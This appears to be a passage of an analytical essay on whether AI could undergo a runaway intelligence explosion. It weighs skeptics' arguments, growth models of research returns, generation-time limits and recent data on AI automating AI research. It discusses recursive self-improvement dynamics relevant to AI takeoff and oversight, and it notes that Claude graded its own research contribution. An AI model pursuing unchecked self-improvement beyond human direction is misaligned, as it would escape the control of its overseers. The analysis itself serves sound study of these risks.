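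A steady yearly gain in points plots as a straight line, but the units are arbitrary. On scales of this kind, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by a roughly constant factor. A straight line on the index is therefore compatible with exponential growth in another measure, such as those odds, and can't show which curve AI progress follows.

The time horizon is measured in more natural units. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%,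 much too little to turn the acceleration into a levelling off.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, nevertheless found that growth had begun to slow. In February they fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Models released around that date had time horizons of between one and a half and two hours in the data they used. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as their paper. Changes in METR's method can't explain a difference that large, so this simple logistic curve was wrong.

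Their second model has held up longer. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do in 2024. The first curve's inflection point is in November 2024 and the second's is in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such curves can look exponential until the last of them flattens, so continued growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Kurzweil also describes growth as a succession of S-curves, but he is more confident that another will arrive. Ge and colleagues present their result as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and they stress that they judged the model only on the data they had fitted it to and that it has more parameters than METR's.

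The second model and METR's exponential agree until about July 2026, just after the measurements became unreliable. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the published plot ends with that model. No one knows whether the horizon has departed from the exponential since then.

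The earlier values also have problems. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that 29% of the human times were expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurement for those tasks. They also found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

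Nguyen and Fithian's correction makes the early part of the curve less impressive, since the leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. But it doesn't support the case for a slowdown, because each doubling after 30 minutes required a larger gain in ability and the doublings kept coming at least as fast. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself. To find out whether it has continued, METR would need tasks that take skilled people weeks, and people willing to spend weeks on each of them.

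## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one harder?

METR's trend comes from years in which people did most of the research. Good's intelligence explosion would begin once AI systems did it, so the trend can't show how fast the explosion would go. A more capable system can do more research than its predecessor, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If difficulty rises faster than ability, each round of improvement takes longer than the last and the explosion doesn't happen.

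In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six arguments that a runaway is improbable. He still predicted that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

1. Thinking faster is not the same as thinking better. A dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess.
2. Human intelligence is one point on a scale that starts with cockroaches, so nothing special need happen when machines pass it.
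3. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.
4. Improvements bring diminishing returns.
5. Intelligence may have limits, and they may not lie far above the human level.
6. No computer can solve certain problems at all, and others grow so hard so quickly that even exponentially better machines would make little headway.

Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a series. Suppose a system starts at an intelligence of 1, its first redesign adds a half, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. After ten redesigns it has reached 1.999, and it can keep improving forever without reaching 2. This limit depends on the halving, which is only an assumption. If each gain were 90% as large as the last, the system would approach 6. Walsh also mentions the complexity brake as a reason to expect shrinking gains.

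Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that gains can shrink without the total ever hitting a limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number but grows very slowly. A thousand terms add up to about 7.5 and a million to about 14.4. A system that had completed one step every second since the Big Bang would now be at about 41. Gains that shrink this way therefore avoid Walsh's ceiling, but they don't produce an explosion unless the steps become much quicker.

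Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh is partly a reply to himself, since he had published nearly the same six arguments a year before Walsh did. Some of his answers are good. He points out that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. On speed, he observes that an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if it ran faster. But a faster processor would help only if someone had already written a program that recognizes speech, which was Walsh's point about the dog.

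Walsh is right that human-level intelligence has no special status in nature, but it matters to Good's argument because people design the machines now. Making machines slightly better hardly speeds up that work as long as they contribute little to it, but once they do most of it, every improvement to them speeds it up.

Walsh considered his third argument one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy called it probably the strongest. Walsh wrote that neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech without improving deep learning itself, and that people find it far easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence by definition beats people at everything, including AI research, but this doesn't explain how a system would become superintelligent. A better answer is that AI research is also a task, and engineers can train systems to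 do it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists early cases, including a system that in 2022 found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Walsh's argument about task skill is therefore much weaker now, though his argument about diminishing returns still has most of its force.

### Organizations that already improve themselves

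Ramez Naam made a similar case in two posts in 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he points out that corporations are already far more intelligent than any one person and already work on increasing their own intelligence. His favorite example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors to design the next ones. Chips improved enormously, but the time each doubling took stayed roughly constant. He adds that the first AI smarter than a person would still be far less capable than all the people who had contributed to building it.

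Naam also calculates what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be only 19%, the one after that about 9%, and no AI in the series would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

The ceiling comes from Naam's unstated assumption that each AI gets a fixed amount of time and starts its design afresh. Suppose instead that each AI builds on its predecessor's work and takes as long as it needs. If the total work still grows with the square of the intelligence, and an AI works at a speed proportional to its intelligence, then intelligence rises by the same amount every year. There is no ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so Naam's conclusion that there would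 be no takeoff still holds.

The square is harder to defend. Naam borrowed it from chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules scale with the square, and he gave protein folding as an example of a problem that stayed hard despite trillions of times more computing power per dollar. Six years later DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. How steeply a problem's difficulty rises can depend on the method, and nobody knows the best method for designing minds.

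William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, because testing improvements would take too long. If an AI wants to try 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each needs ten hours of training and two of testing, one round takes 1.4 years. Running the tests side by side wouldn't help much, because he assumed the first AI would need 10,000 computers. But he expected a soft takeoff. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Hertling used 18 months, and at that pace the same AI would fit on 100 computers after ten years and on one after twenty, so a single AI would have become a population.

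Hertling's point about copies is a serious problem for Naam's comparison with a large staff, because a company that has one artificial engineer can have as many as its computers can run. Hertling's figure of 20 years was also too cautious. A laboratory needs a huge number of processors to train a large model but far fewer to run one copy, so it can run many copies as soon as training ends.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, extended Naam's argument to science as a whole in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He described science as a problem-solving system that has been improving itself for centuries by producing better instruments, computers and methods and using them to do more science. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but he argued that progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder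 and larger groups put more of their effort into communication.

Intel and science are good evidence that a feedback loop needn't cause runaway progress if it improves only the researchers' tools. In both cases people did the thinking, and their brains were no faster in 2014 than in 1971. Engineers had computers a million times better, but they still needed sleep and several years of training. Neither example shows what happens when the researchers improve too.

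### Is intelligence one thing?

Chollet also argued that there is no general intelligence that a machine could simply have more of, because a mind is adapted to a particular body and surroundings. He added that most of what lets people solve hard problems lies outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions, so a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without them would not invent much. Yudkowsky replied nine days later that brains shaped by life as hunter-gatherers have designed spacecraft, so at least some mental abilities carry over to very different surroundings.

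Robin Hanson had made a related objection in 2011 in "The Betterness Explosion", a parody in which someone discovers a theory of betterness. The discoverer uses it to become better, then improves the theory, and after a few rounds is so much better at everything that he can take over the world. The story is silly because "better" isn't a single quantity that a theory could raise. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same, a name for the average of many mental skills. If so, machines will improve through many separate innovations, most of them small, and no single insight will set off the rest.

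LLMs have weakened this objection. As the models grew, they improved at translation, programming, law exams and arithmetic together, though nobody had written a separate program for each. Intelligence therefore looks more like a single quantity than Hanson expected. He could answer that much of the improvement came from spending more on computers and data rather than from insight. Ord adds that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked. He thinks performance may level off on other problems, even with unlimited computing power.

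### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad states the case most carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

1. The singularity hypothesis predicts that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That is an extraordinary claim, and it needs extraordinary evidence.
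2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Physical resources and laws get in the way.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
6. The leading arguments for the hypothesis are not strong enough to overcome these reasons for doubt, so nobody should be very confident in it.

The second premise is that discoveries get harder to make as research continues. Researchers make the easy ones first, just as people fishing in a pond that is never restocked catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from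 the dwindling supply of easy discoveries, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

His best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who published "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" in 2020. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth by the research effort behind it. For chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry kept increasing the effort. They also found that research effort across the American economy had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

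The fifth premise is more doubtful. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But they measured chess and Go in Elo points, and Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, steady gains in points are compatible with exponential growth in another measure, in this case the odds of beating a given opponent.

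Thorstad gives a stronger example. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is convincing evidence that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to transistor counts, but it is weaker evidence about a program's ability to do research, which has to grow in Good's loop.

Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who he said was a little better than the average person at designing things and produced the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Even if the thesis held then, he argues, that is no reason to think it would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small,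 or that it was only an advantage in intelligence.

Nick Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one version, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supported this version with Moore's law and progress in software, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept capacity doubling. Thorstad objects that the effort put into improving chips grew eighteen-fold and that adding transistors doesn't increase intelligence proportionally.

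Both objections are correct, but Thorstad is wrong to conclude from the first that recalcitrance has been rising for hardware. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip did become harder, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort per unit, and later doublings added far more units. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, a roughly two-million-fold increase. Effort rose eighteen-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on the gap between transistors and intelligence, not on the growing difficulty of making chips.

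The replies to Thorstad have mostly been informal. In the discussion under Riley Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), who show that standard models of economic growth can produce hyperbolic growth even as ideas get harder to find. The reply was that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason for doubt that defenders of the Singularity must overcome, and that explosive economic growth is a separate subject. Another commenter argued that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings able to design something smarter than themselves, so intelligence far above ours should be possible. That is a reasonable answer to the idea that intelligence will soon reach a limit, but it doesn't show how fast intelligence could increase.

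### A model of the loop

Erdil and Besiroglu's point is easier to see in a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology, and that several researchers have since applied to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. Then

growth rate of A = k × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the research effort stays the same, growth slows down as A rises.

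Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed. Doubling A doubles the research those computers can do, so effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises as A grows only if λ is larger than β. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Ord writes the model slightly differently, with r standing for 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is the same because both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β.

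Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.5, r = 2 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 1.5, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Time to grow about a thousandfold | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |
| In the long run | infinite after 41 months | exponential | ever slower |

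Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. In the first, each doubling of the software makes the next one take about 1.4 times as much work, but it also doubles the workforce. An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns, and a skeptic has to show that the returns diminish fast enough to rule one out. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, on LessWrong, reproduces names for the two main outcomes, a "software singularity" when doublings get quicker and a "software fizzle" when they get slower.

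If work accumulates, Naam's square law corresponds to a β of 2 and an r of 0.5 in the model, so growth slows over time. The model can't reproduce the ceiling in Walsh's series with any value of β. Even when r is very low, growth continues forever at a falling rate.

Under this model, the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity also proves little. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. For the American economy, research effort doubles every 13 years and income per person about every 35 years, which gives an r of about 0.4. Bloom and his colleagues found falling research productivity in both cases, but r is far above the threshold for chips and well below it for the economy.

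These two figures don't apply directly to AI. People have to build factories to make chips, however clever the design, and adding transistors is not the same as adding researchers. An estimate of r for AI software itself would help.

### How large is r?

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing the progress of each with the effort that went into it. They got about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for programs that recognize images. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used such results, with adjustments, to model an explosion in software alone. They took r to be between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

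That range covers almost every possible outcome. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling takes almost three years if r is 0.4. If r is 3.6, the entire infinite series of doublings finishes in about two and a half years. If r is 1.2, the doublings shorten slowly, from 12 months to 10.7 and then 9.5, and the series takes about nine years. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 42% chance that it is below 1.

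The estimates are uncertain, and more careful counting won't fully fix that. Nobody has a good record of how many people worked on AI software or how good they were. Laboratories also ran their experiments on ever more computing power, which accounts for some of the improvement in software. If a laboratory suddenly had far more artificial researchers but no more computers for their experiments, r could be lower than the history suggests.

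Ord's August 2026 paper gives a reason to be cautious about any estimate of r, and doesn't attempt one. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how a system's speed of improvement changes across all levels of ability, including levels no one has reached. An r of 1.5 measured today could fall below 1 after three more doublings, and an r of 0.8 could rise above 1 if somebody found a better way to train networks. Ord still counts a high measured value as some evidence for an explosion and a low one as some evidence against it. But near the threshold, a small measurement error changes the forecast completely, and he considers measurements of AI ability rough and noisy. Thorstad's objection that one early success can't show what happens later also applies to skeptics' estimates.

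Another limitation of the model recalls Walsh's dog. Because A measures efficiency, a higher A means more or faster artificial researchers, but not necessarily more intelligent ones. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he acknowledges that it does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

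### Why the curve can't reach infinity

In the column with r = 2, growth becomes infinite because the equation lets every improvement take effect at once. A real laboratory has to design, train and test the next model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and since each cycle adds a finite amount, A stays finite.

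He proves that growth in discrete rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any limit. Yampolskiy's harmonic series of gains, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, meets the second condition, so whether it explodes depends on how long the rounds take. If the first round took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the series would explode after all, within a year. If every round took a month, its sum would take more than 80,000 years to reach 14.4.

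In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how progress could become explosive if AI systems took over the work of doubling the speed of computers, and ran on those computers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, then half a year, and the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can fall towards zero. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but it soon stops helping if the model stays the same. A better method of training takes months to put into use, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

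He concludes that an explosion is more likely to be faster than exponential but never reach a date at which growth becomes infinite. Kurzweil took a similar view in 2003. He preferred an equation in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from "a finite world".

This helps the skeptic's case less than it may seem to. If every doubling in the r = 2 column needs a newly trained model, which takes at least three months, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and then three months each. The three-month minimum prevents a mathematical singularity, but software still reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 49 months, instead of 40.

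### How high is the ceiling?

A low enough ceiling on intelligence could do more to prevent an explosion than a minimum generation time could. Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings. The highest applies even to a perfect reasoner, which would have to run experiments to learn some facts and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The available energy and matter set a lower ceiling, and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks set one lower still. Missing training data or flaws in the AI that starts the process might stop progress even earlier. An explosion could therefore end well short of the most intelligent machine that physics allows, and two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

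Many narrow tasks have a maximum level of performance. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which a team of computer scientists solved in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If a program already plays checkers perfectly, a more intelligent successor can't play any better.

Such a ceiling can even look like an explosion when progress is measured on the wrong scale. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99% of tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right about once in 1,000. If its reliability ever reaches 100%, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, even though the system has only reached a perfect score. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite for the kinds of task in METR's collection while the system still lacked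 creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

Walsh writes that there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of intelligence in general, and little reason to think the limit is far above them. The second claim seems too pessimistic. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to pass through a birth canal as a baby, and uses neurons that rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. Machines have none of these restrictions, and in chess they caught up with the best human players and then went well past them. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit of research ability were just above the level evolution reached. How far above that level the limit is remains unknown, and a limit ten times higher would have very different consequences from one a million times higher.

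Ord expects an explosion to pass through stages if each improvement multiplies A by a constant factor. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally A approaches its ceiling and levels off, so the curve is one of Modis's S-curves with a steeper middle.

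The fourth stage would be little comfort to someone who lived through the second and third. Ord points out that the process could be dangerous even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, even if each step was harder than the last.

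## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies now publish figures on their own research, so skeptics and believers can check part of the argument about runaway self-improvement against measurements. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to do much of the research, research to go faster as a result, and the faster research to produce AI that can speed it up again. Most of the headline figures cover the first of these, the share of the work that AI does. AI could do a large share without speeding up research much, and even a large speed-up might not lead to another.

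### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

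Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as programming. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August,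 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

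The investigator and the evaluator were both Claude. Using a separate evaluator keeps the investigator from grading its own report, but both could share a tendency to overrate what AI had contributed. People could estimate the size of this error by grading a few hundred of the tasks themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, which would put them in a good position to do this grading.

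Claude may also have improved less than the steep rise suggests. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude's share was still 1% in March. If many tasks were then just below the line between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August. Similarly, if the pass mark is 50% and every student in a class improves from 48% to 52%, the share who pass rises from zero to 100%.

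### Eight tasks out of ten

Suppose a research project has ten tasks and takes 100 days. Eight of the tasks, such as writing code and drawing charts, take five days each. Deciding what to try takes 30 days, and waiting for experiments takes another 30. If AI does the eight short tasks instantly, the project still takes 60 days, so automating 80% of the tasks makes it only 1.67 times as fast. If somebody needs ten days to check the AI's work, the project takes 70 days and is 1.43 times as fast.

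Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of the original working time s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). In the example p is 0.4, because the eight automated tasks took 40 of the 100 days. To double the project's speed, AI would have to take over tasks that fill at least half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

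Researchers can get around some of the delay by working on several projects at once. Not counting the checking, a project that used to take 70 days of a researcher's own time now takes 30, so the researcher can run 2.3 times as many. But each project still needs its experiments, so the laboratory needs about 2.3 times as much computing power for them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

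Anthropic argues that Claude could bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never learned to choose research directions well, because people would spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that requires such choices. If those choices took up 5% of the original working time, research could go at most 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. That would be an enormous speedup, but it wouldn't compound unless people also got faster at their 5%.

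### How much faster research has become

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the claim plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold.

People are poor judges of such gains. In the 2025 METR study that Stross cited, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objects to using staff surveys for this reason.

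Anthropic has also asked whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on abilities and risks released with the model in September, found no sustained doubling due to AI.

That finding doesn't contradict the poll. Economists often weight an input by its share of total spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. At that weight, staff who produce four times as much multiply the total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. The calculation is crude, but it shows how researchers could honestly report a fourfold gain even if their company's progress hasn't doubled in speed.

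Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If each had done the work of a good researcher and nothing else had held them up, progress should have become far more than twice as fast. Either the agents are much less useful than good researchers, or something other than labour is limiting progress, and probably both are true.

A test for a twofold acceleration would still miss AI making research 1.8 times as fast, a change few skeptics would call trivial. METR made a related criticism of the February risk report, which it thought had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

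The Epoch Capabilities Index is an outside measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on what employees think of their own productivity. It has climbed at a nearly constant rate since 2024, even though AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in the same period. In a September 2026 essay, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", Ramez Naam examined the laboratories' own charts and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

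This is good evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but it doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. If each further gain is harder to achieve, as it was with chips, progress might have slowed without AI's help. Measuring AI's contribution properly would require a comparable laboratory to do the same research without AI, and no leading company is likely to agree to that.

### Research with and without a score

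AI does best on research problems that come with a score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized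 models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without such a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

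For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit to run experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgment. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after testing them on small datasets. When their own AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, they added caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with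 more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 too quickly. The money ran out in just over two days, so the agent couldn't pay for the model during the almost 100 hours it had left.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still have about a 50% chance of failing twice in a row. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do AI research. Still, neither paper came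 close to acceptance, and the reviewers' complaints were specific. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It selected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The rise from one model to the next is more informative than either percentage alone. Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do.

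It is also unclear how much judgment AI progress requires. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, the agents that failed to write a good paper may already be able to do much of the work that moves AI forward. But if the next large gain depends on a new idea, thousands of agents might help a laboratory find it only slightly sooner.

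### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In the loop they study, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner.

To test whether the loop is strong enough, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, the r of the growth model, which they put at about 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the capability gained from more efficient algorithms, about 4.5 points on the Epoch index for each doubling of efficiency. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point. With a return of 1,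 the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which requires effort to rise by about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

Nobody has measured that last quantity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about eleven times as productive. The loop therefore doesn't yet seem strong enough, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

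The result is sensitive to its inputs:

| Change to the estimate | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 15% |
| Staff count for a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

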